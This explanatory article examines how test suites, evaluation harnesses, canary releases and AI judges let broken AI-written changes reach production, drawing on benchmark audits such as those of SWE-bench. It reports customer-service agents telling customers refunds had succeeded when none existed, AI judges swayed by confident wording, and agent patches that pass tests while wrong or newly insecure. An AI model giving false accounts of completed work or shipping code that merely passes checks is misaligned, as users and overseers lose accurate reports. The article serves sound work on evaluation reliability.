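# How automated checks and evaluations let broken AI-generated changes into production

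## What does an automated check prove about a change?

A company that runs a website or phone app may change its code dozens of times a day, and any change can break something that worked before. Software teams therefore put each change through automated checks, which pass or fail it without a person deciding. The most familiar check is the test suite, a set of programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Other checks scan code for known security mistakes or have a language model review it. A change that passes usually goes out to users.

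Language models now write many of these changes, and many products run on a language model, which makes the checks more important. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers' time was scarce even before AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files) began to produce changes. In a large codebase no reviewer inspects the whole system, so a good deal depends on what a passing check proves.

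### From pull request to full release

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a small leap-year function as its running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 and 2024 were leap years, but 1900 was not. Suppose a pension company's software contains such a function, and someone asks an AI agent to tidy it. The agent produces a shorter version that tests only whether the year is divisible by 4. This version is wrong for 1900 and 2100, but right for every year between them.

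The agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its edit into the shared codebase. This triggers continuous integration, the system that builds the software with the edit and tests the result. Not all the tests run at this stage. *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum's chapter on Google's practice, gives the rule of thumb that only fast, reliable tests should run, typically those of the project being changed, because engineers would otherwise wait too long. For the leap-year function, those tests might check 2023 and 2024, both of which the new version gets right.

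A reviewer then reads the edit, mostly looking at the text of the change alongside the test results. Someone who remembers the rule about centuries would catch the fault, but others might miss it when they see a shorter function and passing tests. A language model may also comment on the change, though its comments need checking too. Rao (2025), in *AI in the Pipeline*, describes adding one to his team's process. It flagged a line as unused although code further down relied on it. He now treats such comments as advice unless a conventional code-analysis tool confirms them.

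Once the team merges the edit, slower tests can run on the code with everyone else's edits included. Two changes can each pass alone but fail together. Tannenbaum calls this a mid-air collision, and at Google's scale one happens most days. The code is then packaged with its configuration into a release candidate, because configuration mistakes cause a large share of faults in live systems. The candidate moves through a series of test environments, where larger tests run on it. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon, told InfoQ that the company divides much the same process into four phases (source, build, test and production).

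Even then, a careful company starts with a canary release. It sends the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old version, which still serves the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing a handful of things that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. If the canary does clearly worse, the team can roll back, returning the live system to the earlier version. Otherwise the release goes ahead. Companies add this stage because test environments never quite match the live system, and tests probably do not cover every situation that real users create.

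The leap-year fault would very likely pass the canary as well. A request that returns a wrong date doesn't count as failed and takes no longer than one that returns the right date, and hardly any customers ask about the year 2100 in the few hours or days that a canary lasts. The change would then reach everyone, and some pension schedules that run past February 2100 would be off by a day.

### Oracles, graders and two kinds of change

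To judge an output, a test needs a source of right answers, which testers call the oracle. If the leap-year function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle is whatever establishes that "false" is correct. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. This is called the oracle problem. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines the oracle as what supplies the result that a test *t* ought to have on a version *R* of the software. A team can meet that standard without a complete description of its software. The definition assumes that everyone agrees on the result, but the paper acknowledges that they may not. One engineer may think a subscription begun on 29 February should renew on 28 February, while another thinks it should renew on 1 March.

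Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending any verdict. If someone built the tests by running the agent's faulty function and recording its answers, "true" becomes the expected result for 1900. The tests will then catch later changes to the function but never the fault it already has. A written calendar rule or a separately developed calendar library is easier to defend as a source of expected results. A language model's unaided opinion gives a challenger the least to inspect. This is a conceptual argument about which verdicts people can defend, and Mughal and Bilal do not present it as a measurement of error rates. In practice, a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

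Software that contains a language model often has no single expected output, since a support chatbot, for example, can answer one question well in many ways. Teams then use an evaluation harness, which is software that sets up tasks, runs the AI on them and records scores. The harness includes a grader, which decides whether an output counts as correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes graders that are ordinary code, language models (AI judges) or humans. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. If a booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Teams also use harnesses to evaluate coding agents. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent real bug reports from public software projects and uses each project's test suite as the grader. A solution passes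 if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others.

An AI-written change is one that a model produced, such as the pension company's edit to ordinary software. An AI-product change is an edit to the model, prompt, settings or agent logic of a product that runs on an AI, whoever wrote it. For example, a support team that rewords its chatbot's instructions by hand has made an AI-product change. A change can be both, as when a coding agent rewrites the chatbot's prompt.

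Ordinary code and AI agents need different checks. An ordinary test of a leap-year function gives the same result each time, whereas an agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds three times in four will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A check with a single run would pass that agent 75% of the time, even though it would fail one user in four. Testing an agent also involves more components. Jarmak advises recording the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the retry policy and several other components for every release, because any of them can change how the agent behaves. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likens evaluations of an agent's behaviour to integration tests, which check whether the parts of a program work together.

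The distinction matters because much of the survey evidence covers only changes to AI products. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers companies whose AI agents passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer, so it doesn't measure how often AI-written code breaks a payroll system. Cawley's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a survey about AI-written code.

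### What a pass establishes

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. There are exceptions, and the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra himself discussed some. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a team can test them all. For example, running a leap-year function on every year from 1 to 9999 and comparing each answer with a reliable calendar would show whether the function is correct for those years. Most functions have too many possible inputs for this. One that takes two 64-bit numbers, an ordinary size, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a whole application also depends on its configuration, its stored data and the other services it calls.

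For almost any real change, a pass means only that the checks found no failures in the behaviour they examined. Jarmak therefore treats the correctness of a passing change as a hypothesis. More tests can refute it or make it more credible, but they cannot prove it for inputs nobody tried. A pass can mean even less, because some test runners report success after finding no tests to run. If the machine running the checks crashes, the team has learned nothing about the change, and Jarmak advises holding the change back and running the check again.

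A check can make two kinds of error: a false pass, where it accepts a broken change, and a false rejection, where it refuses a sound one. Anthropic gives an example of a false rejection from a benchmark whose grader marked down the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 and further digits. Testing research uses different terms. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) defines a false negative as a report of "passed" where the test should have failed, and a false positive as a report of "failed" where it should have passed. "Positive" here means that the test found a fault.

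The two vocabularies do not match exactly either. A false pass is an error about the change as a whole, so it can occur without a false negative, which is an error in one test's verdict. The pension company's change was a false pass even though the verdicts for 2023 and 2024 were both correct.

### A worked example

The share of broken changes among those that pass depends on how many changes were broken to begin with, as well as on the quality of the checks. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of 1,000 changes are broken, and that the checks stop 70% of the broken changes and pass 95% of the sound ones.

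The checks pass 60 of the 200 broken changes and 760 of the 800 sound ones. So 60 of the 820 changes that pass, or 7.3%, are broken.

In general, let *b* be the share of all changes that are broken, *c* the share of broken changes that the checks stop (the catch rate), and *s* the share of sound changes that they pass. Then:

broken share of passing changes = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)*s*]

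With the figures above this is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76), which gives the same 7.3%.

The formula shows that a passing change is more likely to be broken when more of the incoming changes are broken. If the checks stay the same but the broken share of changes rises from 20% to 30%, 90 of the 755 passing changes are broken, or 11.9%. A team that trusts its test suite as much as before when code comes from a new source, whether a contractor or a model, is assuming that neither *b* nor *c* has changed.

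False rejections have little effect on this percentage. If the checks passed every sound change, the broken share would fall only from 7.3% to 7.0%. But people have to deal with false rejections, which make up 40 of the 180 rejections in the example. A team tired of chasing them may loosen the checks. Google describes this trade-off for canaries, where overly strict criteria reject good releases and overly loose ones let bad releases go undetected. If the loosened checks pass 99% of sound changes and stop 60% of broken ones, false rejections fall from 40 to 8, but the number of broken changes released rises from 60 to 80.

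An AI that writes code quickly can multiply the number of changes without altering any of the rates. With 3,000 changes at the same rates, 2,460 pass and 180 of those are broken. The proportion is still 7.3%, so a team that watches only percentages won't notice that three times as many broken changes are reaching its users. To return to 60 broken releases at the tripled volume, the team would have to raise the catch rate from 70% to 90%.

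### When a second check helps

Adding another check helps only if it catches broken changes that the existing checks miss. Of the 1,000 changes, the existing checks let 60 broken ones through. Suppose a new check stops half of all broken changes and rejects no sound ones. If its misses are independent of theirs, it stops half of the 60 and leaves 30, but if it misses the same changes they do, all 60 still get through.

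| | Independent misses | Same misses as the existing checks |
|---|---|---|
| New check stops, among the 140 broken changes already stopped | 70 | 100 |
| New check stops, among the 60 broken changes let through | 30 | 0 |
| Broken changes it stops in total | 100 | 100 |
| Broken changes still released | 30 | 60 |

The new check scores 50% in both columns when tested alone on all 200 broken changes. That score doesn't show whether adding the check would halve the number of broken releases or leave it unchanged. A check with the same score could also do better than an independent one, and stop all 60, if it happened to catch the changes the others missed.

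A check's independence depends mostly on the evidence it uses. Jarmak argues that a critique from a second model call is not external evidence merely because it was generated separately. If the second call uses the same code and task description, it produces another inference from substantially the same record. Mughal and Bilal make a related distinction for checks that compare a program with other versions of it. An independently developed version is the strongest reference, existing implementations compared with each other are weaker, and agreement among several versions written by one model is weaker still, because they can share the same error. For example, if a model consistently omits the century rule from its leap-year code, ten programs it writes will all wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year.

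A shared environment can also make checks less independent. Anthropic warns that trials run in one environment may fail together, for example because of a common memory limit, and that files left over from earlier trials can inflate scores. It also recommends combining evaluation methods according to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer has holes and the next layer catches what slips through. This works to the extent that the holes are in different places. For the leap-year function, a second AI reviewer using the same incomplete rule would have missed the same error, but a single test of the year 1900, with its answer taken from a published calendar, would have stopped the change.

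A team choosing a new check can test it more usefully on changes that passed the existing checks and later turned out to be broken. The team learns little from the new check's catch rate on broken changes in general.

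## How can a wrong change pass every check?

The agent's shorter leap-year function passed because no test covered a century year. A wrong change can also pass because the harness records the wrong result, the test environment differs from the live system, or the evaluation is too small to show that the new version is worse than the old one.

### Tests that check too little

An online shop offers "10% off orders over $100, once per customer". Its only test places a single order for $150 and expects a price of $135. An AI agent implements the offer like this:

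```
def price(total):
    return total * 0.9 if total > 100 else total
```

The test passes, but the function never checks which customer is ordering, so someone who places two $150 orders pays $270 instead of $285.

Many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during testing. Here it is 100%. Branch coverage, a stricter version, measures whether the tests have taken every path through each condition, and it would show that no test used an order of $100 or less. If the team adds a test that an $80 order costs $80, branch coverage also reaches 100%, but the customer who orders twice still pays too little. Coverage only measures existing code, and the agent wrote none for the once-per-customer condition. The two tests would also pass if the agent had written "at least $100" instead of "over $100", because neither uses an order of exactly $100.

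Coverage doesn't show whether a test compared the result with an expected value, either. If someone deleted the expected price from the $150 test and left only the order, the same lines would run and coverage would stay at 100%. Coverage is still useful for finding code that no test runs.

Researchers in automatic program repair met this problem long before language models wrote much code. In 2015 Qi and colleagues distinguished plausible patches, which pass every test in the suite, from correct ones, which fix the fault. The discount function is plausible but incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applies the distinction to AI agents and reports patches that pass all the developers' tests but are still wrong. For many other suspicious patches, nobody can tell whether they are correct because the original bug report is too vague. The paper also reports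 that running only the test files the developers had edited noticeably inflates agents' scores. A company that saves time by running only the tests nearest to a change takes a similar risk.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. One of its functions fits a curve to two lists of numbers, x and y, and the task was to make it handle missing values. The only test had values missing from both lists. An AI-generated patch removed the missing values from each list separately and passed the test. But when only x had a missing value, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

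*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a subtler case. An agent had to let a small programming language assign new values to part of a list, including in reverse order. Its patch copied the values one at a time, which passed the tests because they always took the values from a separate list. The patch fails when a programmer copies a list's values back into the same list in reverse order. With the list 1, 2, 3, it first overwrites the 3 with a 1, then later copies that 1 into the first position, giving 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1. Every line of the patch runs in both cases, so line coverage would not reveal the missing test.

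In another example from Yao and colleagues, a program had to produce compressed data smaller than a reference file. The agent's patch cut the data off one byte short of the reference file's length, which made it impossible to decompress. The patch passed because the test compared only the two lengths.

### Graders that record the wrong result

Even a good test is useless if the harness doesn't run it, runs it on the wrong code or misreads the outcome. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) studied a live AI system that builds interactive programs from users' requests. Several of the system's checks load each program in a browser and probe it. If a program looked unsafe to probe, the system skipped these checks and recorded a pass. Across four runs, this happened for 144 of 895 broken programs (16%), but for only 1 of 972 acceptable ones.

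The checks were therefore skipped mainly on the programs that most needed them. A check that catches a share *c* of the broken programs it runs on catches only 0.84 × *c* of all broken programs, so even a perfect check would have let 16% through. Xu counted a program as broken if an AI judge had rejected it or a user had complained, which is a rough measure. The four runs may also have included some of the same programs. Still, the skip rate on broken programs stayed between 15.6% and 16.6% across the runs.

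One check that did run was meant to detect blank screens, but it passed all 90 programs that people had labelled as blank. It raised an alarm only if all the points in a sparse grid had nearly the same colour. It also passed all 149 acceptable programs in the sample, so its results did not help distinguish blank programs from acceptable ones.

An empty test run can count as a success even when the test program reports an error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a project whose instruction file named a test folder that the developers had since moved. The test program found nothing there and reported an error, but the agents often sent its output through a second program, `tail`, to see only the last few lines. The system normally reports only whether the last program in such a chain succeeded, and `tail` had. In 19 of 40 runs with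 Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own fix ran no tests and came back as a success.

Little harm followed, because the printed output still showed that no tests had run. The agents generally tried again, and nearly all of them ended with a working fix. But a release pipeline that checks only the success signal would not detect that no tests had run.

Crashes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *SWE-Factory* (2025) builds benchmark tasks automatically by running a project's tests before and after the developers' own fix and keeping cases where the result changes from failure to success. It relied on the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. In one case, the tests crashed before the fix because a component they tried to load was missing, so none ran. After the fix, all 21 ran and passed. The method counted the crash as an ordinary test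 failure, although the crash gave no evidence that the tests could detect the bug. A benchmark that includes such a task can reject a correct solution because it doesn't supply the missing component.

Other harnesses read the test log and can misread it. SWE-bench's harness searched the log for test names, but some entries ran over two lines. For one task from Django, a web framework, it recorded a test's name as "Regression for #9362", which was a description printed under the real name. Yu and colleagues fixed this and similar faults. The fixes exposed, without any new tests, 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had recorded as passes, and 64 more in a smaller version of the benchmark.

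The same kind of fault also causes false rejections. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes an agent that had correctly set up Apache Lucene, a search library, so that all 108 tests passed. The project used the build tool Gradle, but the harness expected output in the format of a different tool, Maven, and gave the agent a score of zero.

### Results from the wrong version

A test result can be accurate but apply to old code. The official SWE-bench guide tells users who have changed a patch to give the new evaluation a new identifier, so that the harness evaluates the new patch. *AuraForge* (2026), a system for training coding agents to write secure code, deletes old compiled files and rebuilds the software before testing, because otherwise the tests might run the previous version. Jarmak gives the related example of an AI judge that receives only part of a long edit, without any warning, and can therefore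 approve code it was never shown.

A fault of this kind reached users on 23 April 2026 through the merge queue of GitHub, the largest host of software projects. The queue tests pull requests and merges them in turn. Trunk's *Merge Queue* explains that it should have added each change to the latest version of the shared code and tested the result. For a few hours, it instead added each change to the version from which the developer had started work, tested that, and made the result the new shared version. If a developer's copy was 50 edits behind, merging it erased those 50 edits by other people.

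The tests still passed, most likely because the older code was a complete, working program and the tests for the erased edits had been erased too. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 projects, while The Stack quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying 2,804, or about 0.07% of those merged that day. The cause was new code for an unreleased feature, which GitHub had meant to keep switched off. Any change in the queue could erase edits this way, however carefully its author had tested it.

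### AI judges and confident summaries

An AI judge has to interpret its evidence, and the agent it is evaluating often wrote part of it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined customer-service agents that told customers a refund had gone through when the database held no record of one. AI judges read the full conversations and decided whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated conversations with confident phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, regardless of what had actually happened.

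Advani measured the judges by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. No combination of five judge models and several prompts scored above 0.65. Some of the prompts left out the agent's confident closing message, but that was not enough to make the judges reliable.

A later experiment found no such effect for code. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three AI judges on the same patches, with each patch shown alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the agent had written about another task. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed patches that the judges accepted by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

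Li's study gives stronger evidence about cause because each patch served as its own comparison, whereas Advani compared conversations that may have differed in other ways. Both findings could still be right, since judges can read a code patch itself but see the work less directly in a conversation. Li's judges were unreliable too. With no message to sway them, they accepted 40% to 66% of a typical agent's failed patches, depending on the judge. They were also more likely to accept failed patches from more capable agents.

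A judge may also apply a standard the team didn't intend. Li had judges compare two models on simulated retail conversations. By the final state of the database, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 18 points. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in every conversation. Nearly a third of the judge's rejections of Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. The objection had a basis in the policy, but a shop that mainly wanted correct orders and refunds would have released the worse model if it had relied on this judge.

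### A test environment unlike production

Suppose the online shop notices the missing condition and the agent adds it. The code now checks whether the customer has already had the discount, calculates the price, takes the payment and then records the discount as used. A new test places two orders in a row and gets the correct prices, $135 and $150.

A customer clicks twice, and the shop's servers handle the two orders at the same time. The check on the first order finds no earlier discount. The check on the second runs before the first discount is recorded, so it finds none either, and both orders get 10% off. A test that finishes one order before starting the next cannot reproduce this.

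The same code can fail in other ways that depend on its surroundings:

| Difference | In the tests | In production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each customer has one account | Some customers have a second account under another email address | They get the discount twice |
| Load | The lookup searches 50 orders | It searches 40 million and sometimes times out, which the code treats as "no earlier discount" | Returning customers get the discount at busy hours |
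| Permissions | The program may write to the discount records | It may only read them, and the code ignores the error | Customers get the discount every time |
| Other services | A stand-in for the payment company answers "paid" at once | The real company sometimes takes the money but answers late, and the code tries again | Some customers pay twice |

The tests in these examples have correct expected results, and the harness records the outcomes properly. Stand-ins for other services are a particular weakness because whoever writes one decides how the other service behaves. If the programmer wrongly believes that the payment company always answers promptly, the stand-in will always answer promptly too, and the test will pass despite the mistake. This is more likely if one AI writes both the code and the stand-in.

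Test data can cause trouble even when it started out realistic. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a set of test users and connections between them that AI agents had built up one session at a time, without anyone designing the whole. Tests came to depend on data left behind by other tests, and eventually one failed on every run for a reason unrelated to the change under review. This was a false rejection, but Meiklejohn observes that such failures lead people to stop trusting their tests. A team that no longer trusts its tests may well dismiss a real failure and approve a broken change.

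AI products can also pass a trial because the people testing them often make up for their mistakes. In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic workloads break assumptions about software testing. Here's how to cope* (2026), M. Touheed argues that a person testing an agent reads each answer, notices mistakes and asks again, which partly explains why the trial looks successful. When a scheduler later starts the same agent 400 times overnight, nobody is there to notice mistakes or ask again. This is a practitioner's argument, and Touheed gives no measurements.

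Researchers at Princeton University found that most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped working, but that superficial rewording of the instructions could still make them perform worse, some models much more than others. Evaluation tasks usually have one carefully written wording each, while customers phrase the same request in many ways, so a good score may not carry over to customers' requests.

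### Evaluations too small to show a drop

A company rewords the prompt of its support chatbot and wants to know whether the new version is worse. It runs the old version on 200 tasks and the new one on another 200. The old version succeeds 80% of the time on average. The new one succeeds 77% of the time, but the company doesn't know that.

With *n* tasks and a success rate *p*, the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 × 2.8, or 4 points. By the usual 95% standard, the difference has to reach about 8 points before the company can rule out chance. If the company blocks a release only for a drop that large, it will let this worse version through about eight times in nine. About one time in five, the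 worse version will score higher.

The number of tasks per version needed to detect a drop of size *d* is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 95% standard, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. For a 3-point drop from 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0009, or about 2,800 tasks per version. Because *d* is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many tasks.

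The company needs fewer tasks if it runs both versions on the same ones, because differences in task difficulty cancel out when it compares the results task by task. The number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results. Li found a correlation of about 0.6 between pairs of coding-agent versions on SWE-bench Verified, which would reduce the 2,800 tasks to about 1,100. That is still more than twice the benchmark's 500 tasks, with which the company would detect a 3-point drop only about half the time.

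Differences this small are common. Li compared 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 shared tasks. Half of the differences were under five points, and for eleven pairs the tests did not show which version was better.

A company may read "no significant difference" as "no difference". If it does this for five releases in a row, each 3 points worse than the one before, its chatbot's score falls from 80% to 65% even though every release passed its comparison. Comparing the fifth release with the original would very probably expose the decline, even with 200 tasks, because a drop of 15 points is much larger than chance would usually produce.

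### Too few runs of the same task

An agent's results vary from run to run, which can also make one version look better than another when it isn't. Jarmak describes an evaluation in which one setup led another by 0.054 points on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because of one task, where it led by 0.3. When she ran everything three more times, the average lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two setups scored the same on that task.

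Larger studies have had similar results. Jarmak cites one by Bjarnason and colleagues, who collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Running each task more times averages out this variation, but it doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

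By Anthropic's calculation, even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes all eight runs of a task only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). This assumes the same 90% chance on every task. Another agent might always solve nine tasks in ten and never solve the tenth, so it would pass all eight runs on 90% of tasks. With one run per task, both agents score about 90%. A customer who uses the chatbot every day would notice the difference, because the first agent will eventually fail at any kind of request. The second fails only at certain requests, which the company could find and fix. For every model they tested, the Princeton University researchers found a substantial gap between the tasks it could sometimes solve and those it solved every time.

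A string of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. After eight runs with no failures, an agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. A team needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from an agent that fails one time in ten.

Ordinary code can behave the same way when a fault depends on timing, as the shop's double discount does. Suppose the shop adds a test that places two orders at once, and the fault makes this test fail four times in five. If the developer reruns a failing test up to twice and accepts any pass, the faulty code gets through about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

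Developers have good reason to rerun failed tests, because a crashed machine or a timing fault can cause a failure that goes away on the second attempt. Ge and Zhang, whose study Jarmak also cites, found that in 1,960 open-source Java projects, rerunning a build on the same code changed the result 68% of the time. Developers reran only 3.2% of builds, presumably the ones they already suspected, so the figure doesn't apply to builds in general. Jarmak recommends recording every attempt, so that a change that passed on the third try doesn't look like one that passed on the first.

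## How many passing changes turn out to be wrong?

Researchers estimate how many passing changes are broken by checking them again to a stricter standard. They may write more tests, run a security scan or ask someone who maintains the software to review the changes. The share that fails this second check is their estimate of the broken share, which was 7.3% in the worked example of 1,000 changes. The second check also makes mistakes. It misses some broken changes, which lowers the estimate, and rejects some sound ones, which raises it.

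Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which keep the patches that agents submitted and a reference solution for each task, usually the fix that the project's developers wrote. A company deciding whether to release a new change has no reference solution to compare it with.

### Testing the patches again

Yu and colleagues, who found the faults in how SWE-bench read its test logs, also added tests to the benchmark. They collected patches that agents had submitted to the public leaderboards by December 2024 for SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and the smaller SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks). They then ran the new tests, which GPT-4o wrote, on each passing patch and on the developers' fix. Where the patch and the fix behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the code by hand to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

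The study found 36 under-tested tasks, 23 in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with 13 in both. Of the patches that passed on these tasks, 170 of 599 were wrong in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%). Including those hidden by the log faults, SWE-bench had recorded 345 wrong patches as passes.

The 28% and 16% apply only to tasks whose tests were known to be weak. Based on the leaderboard scores, agents on Lite produced roughly 3,450 passing patches across all tasks, and these included 176 of the 345 wrong patches, or about 5% of Lite's passes. Errors on this scale can change which agent looks best. Amazon's agent led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%, but both scored 53.6% after the corrections.

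More wrong patches probably remain. The method works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed, and GPT-4o wrote its tests without seeing the patches they would check. Careful human reviewers also miss weak tests. OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen the tasks for Verified before its release, but 26 tasks with inadequate tests were still included.

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues published a more demanding audit of newer agents. In the audit, an AI agent running GPT-5.5 receives the task description, the patch and the reference solution. It breaks the description into separate requirements and writes a test for each one it suspects the patch violates. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second AI agent reads the task description and removes any test that checks for something the description doesn't require. Without this step,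 the audit would also count patches as wrong when they merely differ from the reference solution, for instance in the wording of an error message.

Of 4,487 solutions that had passed one of five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement of their task:

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Found wrong | Share wrong | Agents' success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
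| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks with hand-written tests, which supplied 63% of the passing solutions and 80% of the wrong ones. Across the other four benchmarks, 18.6% of passing solutions were wrong. The solutions are also not independent, because DeepSWE has about 25 passing solutions for each of its 113 tasks. One disputed requirement may therefore account for many of the wrong solutions.

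The full audit by Yao and colleagues flagged 43% of the 2,931 passing solutions from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon as wrong. They also tried two other methods on the same solutions. SWE-ABS, an existing tool that writes all its tests before seeing any agent's solution, flagged 8.5%. A reduced version of the audit, which examines a few solutions to each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, flagged 64%, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those verdicts.

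They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A test that exposes a real fault in one solution may fail another over a requirement that the description only implies. So for the same code, the measured share of passing changes that were wrong ranged from 8.5% to 64%, depending on who or what judged them the second time.

Datacurve, the company that built DeepSWE, had found a far lower rate in its own audit, which VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reported in May 2026. The company drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used an AI judge to decide whether each patch actually solved the problem. Based on the judge's verdicts, DeepSWE's tests accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time.

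Differences between the samples can hardly explain a gap between 0.3% and 43.5%. Datacurve had an interest in showing that its tests were good, and its judge gave opinions, whereas the later audit produced a test for every fault, which anyone can rerun. At least some of those faults are plainly real, such as the two described earlier from DeepSWE, where one patch garbled a reversed list and another cut a compressed file short. But a runnable test can't show whether a reasonable developer would have inferred the requirement from the task description, and another AI agent made that judgment.

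### Programs that people wrote

Weak tests also pass wrong programs written by people. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site where a hidden official test suite accepts or rejects each contestant's program. People wrote all the submissions in the study, and AI agents only audited the tests.

The sample was 20,375 accepted programs for 106 problems. OpenAI's Codex agent saw each problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote tests designed to break faulty programs. The researchers flagged any program whose output differed from the majority output of eight accepted solutions. Of the 736 flagged programs, they dropped 7 because they could not reproduce the failure, 125 because a larger vote of accepted solutions showed that the expected answer was wrong or in doubt, and 15 because the outputs differed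 only by rounding. The remaining 589, or 2.9% of the sample, were wrong, and they covered 74 of the 106 problems. Adding the findings of four other agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. When people checked a sample of 203 findings, they overturned none.

In any audit of this kind, it matters whether a program failed on an input its problem allows. A contest problem states which inputs a program must handle, such as lists of up to 100,000 numbers, and a program that crashes on a longer list is not wrong. In the five-agent audit, Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs their problem ruled out. Without this step, they would have reported more than twice as many wrong programs.

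A few percent of wrong programs passed even though AtCoder's conditions favour accurate testing. The programs are short, the problem statements are exact, and specialists write the official tests to catch mistakes. The study also excluded problems with several right answers and programs whose only fault was slowness. The official tests were better overall than Codex's, since they rejected 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed.

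The gap between this 2.9% for people and the 34.4% for AI agents doesn't establish that people write better code, because the tasks, the original tests and the auditors all differed. A fair comparison would need people and agents to solve the same tasks, with the same tests and the same auditor.

### Vulnerabilities behind passing tests

Extra functional tests will usually miss a security hole, because the program still does what its users want even though an attacker can exploit it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results. They counted a patch as passing if it was valid Python and passed the functional checks available for the task. They then ran a security scanner and a scoring rule that looks for danger signs, such as user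 input reaching a command that the server executes. The two flagged 252 of the passing patches, and manual review confirmed that 170 of these were insecure.

In one task, a program built a system command from text supplied from outside, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call unchanged. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

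In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task called for, most often by keeping a dangerous function that was already there. In 36, it added a defence that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, it made the software less secure by introducing a weakness that the original code did not have. Most of the other patches left the software about as insecure as before, with the added danger that the team now believed the problem was fixed.

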